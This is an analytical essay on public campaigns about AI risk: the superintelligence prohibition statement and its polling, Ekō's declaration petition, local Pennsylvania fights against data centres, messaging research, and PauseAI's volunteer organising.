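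Attention can also rise a lot without much else changing. In 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote about having a preventive double mastectomy after a test found a dangerous BRCA gene mutation. Using insurance records for about 9.5 million American women, Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena (2016) found that daily BRCA testing rose by 64% in the following weeks, after allowing for the trend a year earlier. Mastectomy rates did not change. Among women who took the test, the share who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%, probably because many of the additional women tested were at low risk. In a survey of 2,572 American adults, Dina Borzekowski and colleagues (2014) found that about three-quarters knew Jolie's story, but fewer than one in ten could interpret her risk correctly. People who knew the story understood the risk no better than people who didn't.

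Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris in September 2024 shows a similar gap. About 406,000 people followed her link to a federal voting website within a day. In an ABC News/Ipsos poll that month, 81% of respondents said the endorsement made no difference to their vote, 6% said it made them more likely to support Harris, and 13% said it made them less likely to. People are poor judges of what influences them, so the 13% may mostly have been Republicans expressing disapproval.

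None of this research concerns AI. Winfrey's fans could vote for a candidate on a known date and Swift's could fill in a form, but people worried about superintelligence had nothing comparable to do after signing. Like the cancer risk Jolie described, the risk from superintelligence is hard to understand, and experts disagree about it far more than they do about BRCA mutations. The statement probably made more people aware that serious figures were worried, but these studies give little reason to expect that its readers understood the danger better or went on to campaign.

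### The poll and the party divide

The institute released the statement with a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October and found that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed. Another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. In its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute (2025) added that 73% supported robust regulation and 12% opposed it.

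Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, which included the claims that many researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman rapidly, perhaps within weeks, and that supporters foresee enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The poll therefore measured opinion after a short briefing on a subject many had rarely considered. Some questions were also awkwardly worded. Asked about the potential extinction of humanity, 66% called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may dismiss the danger, but others were probably confused by the double negative.

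Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible from 100%. That 95% includes about 11% of respondents who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. The 64% is a better measure of support for something like the statement.

Opposition crossed party lines before the statement launched. Bryson Gillette described the 64% who were opposed as ideologically similar to adults in general, and slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans. Those content to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions leaned Republican, with 47% identifying with the party. The firm finished its interviews more than two weeks before the launch, so the agreement cannot have come from seeing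 that both Bannon and Rice had signed.

The names might still have kept the parties from dividing later. Testing that would require asking the same question repeatedly, breaking the answers down by party, and preferably comparing them with answers on an issue that had no such list of names. The institute's next poll can't be used for this test. For *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Future of Life Institute (2026) gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements in February 2026, and over eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. Hardly anyone campaigns against human oversight, so this is little evidence of how people view a prohibition, and the earlier poll sampled all adults rather than likely voters.

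Politicians had more reason than voters to divide over superintelligence. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science office, had dismissed existential risk shortly before the launch, and that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In September 2026 the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. If voters come to see a ban as a left-wing idea, Bannon's signature from a year earlier is unlikely to change their minds.

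### Objections to the statement

Prince Harry has no expertise in AI. The institute can point to the scientists who signed, but a complaint by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, also gives a reason for including celebrities. He said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and an actor's opinion on that question counts as much as an engineer's. This is a fair defence of the demand for public buy-in, but celebrities cannot help to establish that superintelligence would be dangerous.

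Famous names also put some people off. The organisers responded by recruiting so widely that most readers would find somebody they respected, though most could also find somebody they disliked. Conservatives were a harder audience, as 29% of them trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety in the Bryson Gillette poll, compared with about 20% of all adults. Beck and Bannon may reach some of these people, but the institute hasn't published any test of whether they did.

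A more serious problem is that the demand is too vague to enforce. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the press release, which uses "most" instead. A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the preamble's, and developers would need to know in advance which training runs to avoid. Nobody is responsible for deciding when scientists agree, or whether 51% support counts as strong buy-in.

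Stuart Russell, who signed, replied that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That policy is reasonable, and regulators already apply it to new medicines, but it is milder than the word "prohibition" suggests. A signatory who wanted superintelligence stopped for good could read the statement as calling for that. Mindplex's critic read it as an outright prohibition and called it a futile and potentially dangerous attempt to halt technological progress. As with the other letters, the loose wording probably helped to collect signatures, but it left the difficult decisions to whoever would write the law.

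Attention also faded quickly. Even on the institute's higher count, about nine-tenths of the signatures collected by June 2026 had arrived by late November 2025. Few signers seem to have subscribed to the institute's newsletter, the main channel of its own. It advertised more than 60,000 subscribers when the statement came out and more than 70,000 by mid-2026. If most signers had subscribed, the list would have roughly doubled. The institute may hold signers' addresses separately, since it checks signatures by email, but these are useful only if it sends signers requests.

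### Prince Harry returns to children's safety

Harry kept talking about AI, but mostly about risks other than superintelligence. In September 2026 he spoke at the Clinton Global Initiative, a meeting of political, business and charity leaders in New York. According to Scripps News, he focused on the danger that chatbots pose to children. He called AI the "ultimate sycophant", said it wanted a child's attachment as well as attention, and cited a lawsuit alleging that chatbots had contributed to the deaths of teenagers. He spent a small part of the speech calling for slower development and mentioning developers' own warnings about losing human control.

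Prince Harry had already attacked social media companies at the same event in 2024, and the superintelligence press release described him and Meghan as "digital safety advocates". A celebrity who joins a campaign brings his existing causes and unrelated news about himself. The Scripps News report, for example, also covered a broken teleprompter and the couple's difficulties with King Charles.

The change of emphasis may help win support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that nearer harms raise public concern more effectively, and parents can worry about a chatbot that encourages a teenager to confide in it without having a view on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute has also moved towards this subject. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies, ordered by the Republican governor Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm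 from AI companion apps.

But protecting children from chatbots requires different laws from stopping superintelligence. In October 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. If every government passed such a law, it would satisfy many of the parents Harry had worried, but the companies could keep training more powerful models.

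## A million-signature petition and a small-town petition

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 had a much broader coalition than AI-risk groups usually assemble. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and about 35 other organisations. One of these, Ekō, had already run its own copy of the superintelligence petition and set out to collect a million signatures for the declaration.

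Meanwhile, people in small American towns were signing petitions against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Some petitions had only a few hundred or a few thousand names, yet several of the projects they opposed did not go ahead.

### The drive for a million names

Ekō wrote at least two sign-up pages with very different wording. *Pro Human Declaration* accuses "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of infiltrating government to keep AI unregulated. Visitors read about surveillance, addicted children and propaganda, then endorse five headings on human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. *The Human Statement* has photographs of friends at sunset and a much shorter demand: "Powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control." Both pages link to a fuller text, but neither page mentions extinction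 or superintelligence.

Some evidence supports the attack on billionaires. *UK Compass*, which draws on a December 2025 survey of British adults, found that reining in billionaires' power over technology was the only framing tested that appealed to both Greens and voters for Reform UK, on the populist right. The messages respondents rated most persuasive named somebody responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Ekō's angrier page has the first two, but neither page names a law for a government to pass. A policymaker who received all these signatures together would also struggle to tell whether the signers wanted to break up large companies, protect children or keep an off switch.

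On 4 September 2026 the friendlier page showed 340,000 signatures, about a third of the target. This is Ekō's own rounded figure, with no breakdown by country or by how people found the page. It is nearly five times the 71,390 names shown on the superintelligence statement's website in July. The milder demand may have helped, but Ekō also had experience running large online petitions and its own supporters whom it could ask to sign.

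Each signer gets a personal link, which Ekō asks them to share with three people they trust. A diagram shows one name becoming three, then nine, then 27. If every recipient signed and did the same, a chain started by one person would exceed a million names in the thirteenth round.

Real chains usually die out, because each signer brings in fewer than one new signer on average. Suppose that everyone sends the link to three friends and one in four of those friends signs. Each signer then brings in 0.75 others, who bring in more, and so on. Each person Ekō recruits directly eventually leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 signatures, including their own, so Ekō would need to recruit 165,000 people directly to collect the remaining 660,000 names. If signers contact only one friend each and one in five signs, each direct recruit leads to only 1.25 signatures, and Ekō would have to recruit 528,000 people.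 These rates are invented, but they show why a campaign with a sharing scheme still needs emails, press coverage or advertisements. If it uses advertisements, it relies on the platforms that sell them.

Signers gave a name, an email address and a country, and had little else to do except share the link. On the friendlier page they could also agree to hear about "this and similar campaigns", which let Ekō contact many of them directly. Neither form asked for a postcode, so Ekō could not tell a legislator how many signers lived in the district without asking them. Ekō addressed the statement to "the companies and governments shaping powerful AI", none of which had to reply by a set date.

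### How online petitions grow

Most online petitions attract very few signatures. Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri tracked more than 8,000 petitions to the British prime minister's office for *Petition growth and success rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street website* (2013). About 94% failed to collect the 500 signatures then needed for an official response. Successful petitions usually grew fast, and the number of first-day signatures significantly predicted the final total.

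In *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2017), the same researchers tracked the hourly growth of 20,000 petitions on a later British government site and 1,800 on a White House one. Over 99% of the British petitions missed the 10,000 signatures required for a response, and only 0.1% reached the 100,000 required for a parliamentary debate. The researchers estimated that a petition's existing reach almost stopped producing new signatures within about 10 hours in Britain and 30 hours in the United States, so its fate was virtually settled after a day or two.

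Unlike a typical petition on a government site, Ekō's is run by an organisation with staff and a mailing list, which can restart growth by sending another email. But the research suggests that Ekō will have to keep sending emails and can't rely on signers passing the petition to friends to reach a million signatures.

Reaching an official threshold may also achieve little. In 2019 more than six million people signed a petition to the British parliament to revoke Article 50 and keep the country in the European Union. MPs debated it, and the government refused. Officials must answer a petition that reaches such a threshold or consider debating it, but they can still reject its demand. Ekō chose its target of a million signatures itself, so reaching it would not oblige officials even to respond or consider a debate.

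Some local petitions in the United States have legal force. In East Whiteland Township, Pennsylvania, residents who opposed a 1.5-million-square-foot data centre collected at least 500 signatures to put a question on the ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that voters would decide on 3 November whether to add two members to the township's board of supervisors. The result could change who makes the next decision about a data centre.

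Petitions with legal force have stricter rules about who can sign. Campaigners in Trenton, Ohio, wanted a public vote on banning data centres larger than 25 megawatts. The city council rejected their petition for having too few signatures, after a dispute over the meaning of "elector" in the city's charter. According to WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026), supporters planned to challenge the decision in the state's supreme court.

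### The petition that supposedly killed a data centre

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, contrasts one of these local fights with PauseAI's protest in London in February 2026, which drew about 300 people. The writer, a technology founder new to AI safety, claims that in the same period a single small-town petition in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and "killed the project outright". The claim is unconfirmed because the writer does not name the town and the number doesn't match the signature counts reported in the state's better-documented disputes.

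The comparison is uneven in any case, because marching takes much more effort than signing and so shows stronger commitment. In the Pennsylvania disputes that local reporters covered well, residents did much more than sign.

The fullest account comes from Montour County, where the power company Talen Energy wanted to rezone more than 800 acres from agricultural to industrial use. The change would have let a data centre developer apply to build there. Sam Burleigh, who works in a poultry hatchery, helped start a four-member opposition group in August 2025. About 120 people came to its first town hall meeting four days later, he told Inside Climate News for its article *Grassroots Resistance to Data Centers Rises in Pennsylvania*. Members knocked on doors, set up tables at community events and ran a website listing meeting dates.

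In November the county planning commission heard the case. A farmer told Bucks County Beacon that one meeting ran from nine in the morning until four in the afternoon, with only about an hour and a half taken up by Talen and Amazon Web Services and the rest by residents. The Standard's *Trumps push for more AI data centers faces backlash* described more than 300 people at a November evening meeting, most of them Trump supporters. Food & Water Watch's *Montour, PA Planning Commission Recommends Against Rezone for Data Center* (2025) reported that the commission advised against the rezoning on 19 November. The county's three commissioners, who had the final say, unanimously rejected it on 10 February 2026.

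By Burleigh's count, about 3,000 people had signed the group's petition, roughly twice the population of the township where the land lies. The group later claimed more than 14,000 signatures, which would be over three-quarters of the county's 18,000 residents, including children. Either many signers lived elsewhere or the group added several petitions together. Local petitions often attract outsiders. In another township, Rehrig (2026) thanked more than 5,200 signers "regardless of your location" in *True community has no borders*.

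Burleigh attributed the decision to the strength of the opposition. But Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania County Denies Rezoning Plan That Would Have Allowed a Data Center* reports that Rebecca Dressler, the chair of the commissioners, said Talen had offered no evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms to the public. Both explanations could be true, since residents spent months pointing out those harms, but the record doesn't show how much the petition contributed compared with the hearings and the planning commission's advice.

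Other cases differ a good deal.

| Place in Pennsylvania | Reported signatures | What the developer needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montour County | About 3,000, or over 14,000 on the group's later claim | Rezoning by three county commissioners | Unanimous refusal in February 2026 |
| Plymouth Township | More than 1,000 | Approval from the zoning board | Withdrawal in November 2025 over a missing sale agreement |
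| South Annville Township | 590 | Rezoning of 58 acres | Withdrawal in May 2026 |
| Upper Merion Township | More than 17,000 | Approval from the township board | Refusal, with the chair citing missing plans |

South Annville is the closest of these to the story about the 1,800 signatures. A resident created the *South Annville Data Center Opposition Petition* (2026) on 13 April and addressed it to the township's three supervisors by name. A month later the developer dropped its $1.7 billion plan, according to *$1.7bn Lebanon County Data Center Plan Withdrawn by Developer* (Oladimeji, 2026). The timing makes it plausible that local opposition influenced the company, but it doesn't show that the petition's 590 signatures were enough.

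Plymouth Township shows why that kind of inference is risky. Hundreds of residents came to the zoning board expecting a long argument, but the developer's lawyer withdrew the application. MontCo.Today's *Organizers Celebrate Small Win in Fight Against Conshohocken Data Center* (2025) explains that the site's owner had pointed out that no agreement of sale had been finalised, which left the developer without legal authority to continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Conshohocken-area AI data center proposal abruptly withdrawn over legal issues* (2025) noted that the developer could apply again at any time. Residents were still fighting a data centre proposal in the township the following August.

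Tina Garzillo, who chairs the Upper Merion board, said the same developer had not supplied landscape, traffic, emergency or sewer plans. WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia* reports that dozens of residents also pleaded with the board before it voted. The board had both a large petition and a weak application before it, and may have needed the application's weakness to justify a refusal that the petition made popular.

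### Why local opponents had more leverage

Talen needed the county commissioners' permission, so residents only had to persuade three people to leave the land as it was. Ekō needs legislatures to pass new laws, probably in several countries, and if any one of them refused, companies could remain free to train models there.

The commissioners who decided in Montour also answered to many of the people who complained. Even if most of the 3,000 signers lived outside the township, those elsewhere in the county could still vote for or against the commissioners. Three thousand people is equal to a sixth of the county's population. The 340,000 names on *The Human Statement* would be a smaller share of the population in almost any large country, even if every signer lived there.

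The local timetable also helped. Residents knew when the hearing was and could ask each other to attend, and the commissioners then had to vote yes or no. In Archbald, another Pennsylvania town, a legal deadline forced the council to decide on a large project in March 2026. Residents packed the building and the council voted no, DeSmog's *Pennsylvania Town Votes Buzzer-Beater 'No' on Data Center Mega-Project* (2026) reported. By contrast, a politician who receives the Human Statement can praise it and put off a decision indefinitely.

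But local victories can be fragile. Pennsylvania municipalities generally have to leave room somewhere for every lawful use of land, and Duquesne University's *PA Moves to Restrict Data Centers* calls the planning code a peculiar constraint on them. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organiser for the environmental group Food & Water Watch, told Spotlight PA (2025) that "you have to put it somewhere" and advised towns to write strong rules that keep data centres in industrial districts. Burleigh fears that the next proposal in Montour will be for land already zoned for industry, where residents would have a harder argument to make.

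A refusal can also end up in court. East Vincent Township rejected a 1.9-million-square-foot project in May 2026, and the developer planned to appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Officials deny controversial 1.9 million square foot data center* (2026). Fortune (2026) described another place where construction of a data centre began weeks after residents voted against it.

Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs that tracks local opposition, has the most widely quoted national figures. It found that opponents blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, 833 active opposition groups in 49 states, and more than 235,000 petition signatures. Many of these projects may still go ahead, because the totals combine delays with cancellations, and Fortune reported only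 a little over 20 cancellations for that quarter. Data Center Watch attributes the disruption to local opposition, but developers have other problems too, such as the missing sale agreement in Plymouth Township.

Local groups gathered fewer signatures than the Human Statement, 235,000 against 340,000, but they gathered them in many separate disputes, in which a board often had to make a decision.

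These disputes eventually reached state politics. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had championed a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centres and offered developers faster permits. In August 2026, while running for re-election, he announced restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reports a July poll that may explain the change. In it, 56% of voters approved of Shapiro overall, but only 24% approved of his handling of data centres. Some people who had voted for him in 2022 said they might stay at home or write in another name. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had also moved away from supporting data centres and called for a temporary halt.

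This is much stronger evidence of salience than a poll majority alone. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator, said her office heard about data centres more than any other subject, and her staff counted 504 emails on them in 2026, according to Good Good Good's *Data center proposals keep coming to Pennsylvania*. Shapiro said he changed his position after listening to residents, though a governor seeking votes has an obvious reason both to listen and to say he did.

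### Which warnings move people to act

People who opposed data centres mostly talked about electricity bills, water, noise and house prices. Some researchers think campaigns against dangerous AI should likewise start with harms people can picture in their own lives.

The cross-party case for this comes partly from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate accelerating change, and see no connection between extinction stories and their own lives. They also identified two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as especially receptive and more likely to take part in civic action. The Seismic Foundation, which co-published the paper, later endorsed the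 Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Ekō's sign-up pages closely match the paper's advice.

Social Change Lab tested a similar idea in Britain in a preregistered trial, with the plan recorded in advance. According to the LessWrong post, 3,467 adults read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

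The post doesn't explain how Social Change Lab built the index, so these scores don't establish that environmental warnings work seven times as well as extinction warnings. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the best-performing message at 100 and scaled the others against it. As a hypothetical example, 25% of a comparison group might sign a petition, compared with 26% of people who read about extinction and 32% of people who read about the environment. If the comparison group counts as 0 and the best message as 100, extinction would score (26 − 25)/(32 − 25), or about 14 out of 100, even though its signing rate was only six percentage points below that of the best message.

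A difference of that size might also be due to chance. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, Social Change Lab planned eight conditions for each study. If the British trial kept all eight and divided participants evenly, each condition had about 430 people. With around a quarter of them signing, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about six percentage points. The conditions at the top and bottom of the table could still be ranked correctly, but the order of those in the middle would be very uncertain.

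The petition is the most valuable part of the design, because people often misjudge what will move them. The London School of Economics described a climate study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent instructions worked better. But the post gives the petition result only for all participants combined, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction.

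According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to present harm and to harm to others they felt responsible for. These findings fit the data centre disputes well. Anger may not be what causes people to act, though, since people who were already politically active may both get angry more easily and sign more petitions.

Jobs ranked near the top in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues but only in the middle in Social Change Lab's, which is not very surprising because the two used different messages and measures. More importantly, extinction came last in both, so a campaign that wants hundreds of thousands of signatures has good reason to avoid leading with it. A network of volunteers, however, needs a few people who will give up their evenings for years. A warning about extinction could still be the best way to find them even if it doesn't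 move most readers, though neither study tested this.

### Would a petition about water restrain frontier AI?

The main objection to starting with concrete harms is that governments may fix those harms and do nothing else. Before he changed his position, Shapiro promised the state's "full support" to developers who supplied or paid for their own power, were open with communities and trained local workers. A company could meet all these conditions and then use the building to train a model that nobody knows how to control.

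Pennsylvania voters were angry about data centres, but the legislature settled for a disclosure rule that has nothing to do with the capabilities of AI models. Legislators introduced at least 30 bills on data centres from January 2025, including one for a three-year moratorium, and nearly all of them supported ending a tax exemption for the equipment. But the budget deal of July 2026 only required data centres above 10 megawatts to report their energy and water use each year.

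Refusing permission for individual data centres could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer or more expensive. So far, companies have mostly looked for other ways to build. Good (2026) reported that Talen's chief executive, Mark McFarland, called the Montour decision a "short-term hurdle" and still planned to sign a one-gigawatt data centre contract for delivery in 2028. Fortune found that large technology companies were increasing their spending while local opposition grew.

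The LessWrong post argues that narrow campaigns can lead to broad laws. Its example is the campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material on social media. The campaign began with children and Instagram, and the eventual Online Safety Act gave Ofcom, Britain's existing communications regulator, wide powers over online platforms. The post argues that rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight could grow in the same way, with the public applying pressure and experts drafting the laws. The writer admits that the overlap with rules for frontier AI is "the least proven claim" in the argument.

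The example supports a campaign about chatbots and children better than one about water. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager needs access to the model and people who can test it, while a planning board checking a cooling system needs neither. The regulator could later use both to look for more dangerous abilities. People who joined over their electricity bills may also feel misled if organisers only later reveal their worry about extinction, which is a good reason to tell them at the start.

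## PauseAI: turning online sign-ups into an organisation

PauseAI asks its supporters for much more than a signature. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and began by gathering people on Discord, an online chat service. Three years later it had groups in more than 15 countries and, by its own account, thousands of supporters and volunteers. It says its total budget over those three years was less than $600,000. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.

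### From a chat server to national chapters

At first the group held weekly online calls for new members, most of whom had never campaigned before. Some handed out flyers in their own countries or wrote to politicians, and a few found enough people nearby to start a national chapter with its own server and weekly call. By mid-2025 Britain, France, Germany and Australia had chapters, and Romania and Spain followed.

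Early groups often depended on one or two people, and some collapsed when those people moved away or got busy. The German chapter now tries to prevent this. When somebody in a new city seems willing to lead, a full-time volunteer helps plan the first event, then travels there to hand out flyers with the local members. The new group joins a monthly call with the others and can ask for topics and activities for its meetings. The chapter also checks that the group could survive if its leader left.

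PauseAI calls its approach recursive organising: organisers train new organisers, who then train others. About 60 volunteers from around the world came to its first training conference in London in June 2025. The Germans among them went home and organised a petition that 150 professors signed. Another volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, started and funded a second conference, held in Brussels in February 2026.

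Until late 2025, a leadership team of about twenty people ran PauseAI, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid staff has since taken over under Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years before building the French chapter unpaid. Chapters choose their own activities but must follow shared positions and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI therefore has people with the authority to change tactics or negotiate, which Tufekci found missing from many movements that grew quickly online.

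PauseAI is short of money, however. In June 2026 it expected its funds to run out in October, though a donation soon afterwards was expected to add about two months. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and after its February march it had no funding secured beyond June. The Australian chapter runs on volunteers, so it expects to carry on whatever happens to the central budget.

### Meetings with politicians

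One of the Australian chapter's founders is a maths teacher with no political connections who started writing to politicians in early 2025. Another volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and got a meeting with a staff member, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, given how worried Australians seemed in surveys, though people who are worried don't necessarily write to politicians.

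The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails, compares the replies and can send an experienced volunteer to a first meeting. In Tasmania, one letter was enough to get a meeting. These are the volunteers' own accounts, and getting a meeting does not mean that a vote will change.

The British chapter has more visible results. In August 2025 more than 60 politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The letter cited the company's failure to give the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to the next major version. The letter may have helped, but the order of events is the only evidence for that.

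Joseph Miller, who runs the British chapter, believes that three MPs used its notes in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that the chapter had proposed. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the chapter had drafted for a cyber security bill. This is better evidence of influence, though tabling an amendment doesn't make it law. The chapter also said that a film screening in Parliament had helped to inform MPs and peers, but Miller later put the audience at two MPs, one peer and four or five staff.

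The Brussels conference ended with a public session in the European Parliament. PauseAI says that one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position at the session but said she needed more public support to act. The group sees this as confirmation that politicians need organised voters behind them. She may well have meant it, but citing a lack of public support is also a polite way to put off a decision, much like the pleas of limited authority that Lipsky described.

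### Do the protests double in size every seven months?

Two people came to the first protest by PauseAI's British chapter, and a few dozen came to one in the summer of 2025. In late February 2026, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind drew about 300 people at its peak. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also reports that Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.

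PauseAI UK says that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. This estimate is based on few protests and changes a great deal depending on which ones are compared. The table counts "a few dozen" as 40 and assumes that the first protest took place in May 2023, the earliest possible month.

| Points used | Doubling time | When a march would reach one million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people in May 2023, 300 in February 2026 | 4.6 months | Mid-2030 |
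| 40 in summer 2025, 300 in February 2026 | 2.8 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 40 in summer 2025, 150 in February 2026 | 4.2 months | Mid-2030 |
| PauseAI UK's own estimate, starting from 300 | 7 months | End of 2032 |

The third row counts only half of the February marchers, because PauseAI says it and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers. The first row depends heavily on a tiny protest, where one extra person would have raised the doubling time from 4.6 months to 5.0.

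Miller accepts most of these problems. When a reader challenged the estimate, he replied that he hadn't meant anyone to take seven months seriously as a specific number. He said a protest in February 2025 had been small because he was busy, and that attendance always depended on how much work went into organising. The attendance figures therefore partly reflect how hard a few people worked, and those people can't keep doubling their hours. PauseAI UK imagines a million people marching on Westminster, but only after an AI disaster has frightened the country. Miller put the chance of such a disaster at about 30%.

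Even if marches keep doubling, the number of committed volunteers may not. A march takes up one afternoon, and people may come because of a friend, a news story or a partner organisation. Running a local group takes skills that newcomers usually learn from existing volunteers, and PauseAI says newcomers already arrive faster than it can absorb them. After the February march, Miller counted about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked.

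The British chapter wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Suppose it starts with its 20 most active people, every organiser trains one new organiser a year, and half of the existing organisers quit each year. The chapter would grow by 50% a year and reach 10,000 in about 15 years. If every organiser trained three people a year instead, it would take about five years. These rates are invented, but they show why keeping and training volunteers could matter more to PauseAI than the size of its next march.

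### From an online contact to a participant

One of PauseAI's full-time volunteers was a software developer who had learned about the risks of AI from podcasts. In January 2026 the developer watched a recorded talk from the London conference and joined the Discord server, where members were welcoming and invited newcomers to online meetings. In February the developer went to Brussels and for the first time met people in person who shared the same fear. By March the developer had quit work to volunteer.

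Most people who join a chat server do nothing of the kind, but personal contact seems to matter. The sociologist Doug McAdam (1986) studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. The main difference was that those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of activism than those who withdrew. The two groups differed much less in the strength of their convictions. Damon Centola's *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) offers an explanation. People can pick up news from one distant acquaintance, but they usually need encouragement from several people they trust before they do something costly or controversial.

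PauseAI tries to create these ties through its local groups and conferences. Its British chapter finds it easier to attract people to a talk than to a protest, so it holds the two close together and invites people who register for the talk to the protest.

Advertising can bring in strangers for that first talk. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran the Facebook trial of climate messages mentioned earlier with the protest group Extinction Rebellion UK. For a week before local talks in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, they showed adverts to more than 350,000 users within 30 kilometres. Each user saw one of six versions, chosen at random. The text either told people to act, with a phrase about not standing by idly, or politely invited them. The picture showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people.

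Telling people to act produced more clicks than asking them, and it worked best with the picture of a flood, better than with the protest pictures that Extinction Rebellion normally used. People in Birmingham responded most and people in Cardiff least, although Cardiff faces a greater risk of flooding. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) adds that users aged 45 and over were more likely to click.

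LSE ranked the adverts without saying how far apart they were, and a trial this large can detect very small differences. Each version would have reached about 58,000 people. If 1.0% clicked on the polite version and 1.2% on the urgent one, the urgent version would get about 700 clicks instead of 583, too large a difference to be chance. If one in twenty of those who clicked then came to a talk, the urgent version would bring in 35 people instead of 29, spread across three cities.

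The researchers did not measure attendance. In LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Ganga Shreedhar says there is probably a big gap between clicking and showing up. The urgent advert might attract people who click on impulse and stay at home. She thinks the advert worked because a forceful tone suits a visible emergency. That makes the result harder to apply to AI, because British people know what a flooded street looks like but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control.

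### Supporters who care about something else

An organiser at PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less concerned about extinction than about other AI issues. The organiser's chapter gives factual answers to questions about topics such as data centres, then returns to extinction.

The London march attracted a similar mixture. Transformer found that many marchers were worried about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were using artists' work. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, but another speaker, who had won a case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI, and these might choose a pause or something else, such as better pay for illustrators.

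PauseAI later claimed that people who came because of present harms had converged on its demand for a pause during the discussion at the end. An attendee disputed this, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the pause demand before the march began. The attendee, who supports PauseAI, was also disappointed that one of its speakers never mentioned extinction.

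PauseAI UK treats worry about nearer dangers, such as job losses or autonomous weapons, as a step towards worry about extinction. Some people will surely come to worry about extinction too, but others may leave once a government has dealt with their own complaint.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the fullest argument that such a movement would do more harm than good. He starts by claiming that arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract a crowd, so organisers will have to recruit people with very simple messages about their fears over jobs, the environment or large technology companies. The London march mostly supports this. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that technical experts underestimate how well the public can follow complex subjects, but people who understand an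 argument may still not give up a Saturday to march for it.

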